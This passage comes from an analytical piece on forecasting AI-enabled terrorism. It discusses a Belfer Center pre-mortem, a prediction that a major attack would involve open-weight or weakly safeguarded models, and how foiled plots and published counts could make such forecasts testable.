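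Trials can't measure the number of willing attackers or the number of casualties, so modellers will still depend on case studies and on intelligence that they may not be free to cite.

### Predictions about the first major attack

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from Harvard's Belfer Center (October 2026), studies how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine predictions that a future attack could prove wrong.

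Stephen Casper, a co-author, explained the work to Pazzanese (2026) in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*. The group defines a major event by the casualty and damage thresholds in California's law. Casper expects that a very large event will probably involve either an open-weight model or a leading closed model with poor safeguards.

This prediction is easier to test than a warning that AI "could" help terrorists. It would be wrong if investigators traced an attack to a closed model with strong safeguards. But any safeguard that an attacker gets past is likely to look weak afterwards. To make the test fair, someone would have to rate the leading models' safeguards before anyone knows which model an attacker will use. As with the British warning about infrastructure, investigators would also need to agree on how much help from AI counts, since a terrorist might have used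 a chatbot only to translate a message.

Even a clear result would test only part of a risk model. Casper's prediction is about what kind of AI will be involved if a major attack happens. It gives no rate of attacks, so a long period without one can't count against it, and it doesn't separate chemical attacks from the other two kinds. Foiled plots might provide a quicker test, because they are more common than successful attacks and the police often recover the plotters' computers. A modeller could predict what share of chemical plots will involve substantial help from AI, and how often that help will deal with a problem that had stopped earlier plotters. To make these predictions testable, governments would have to publish at least the counts.
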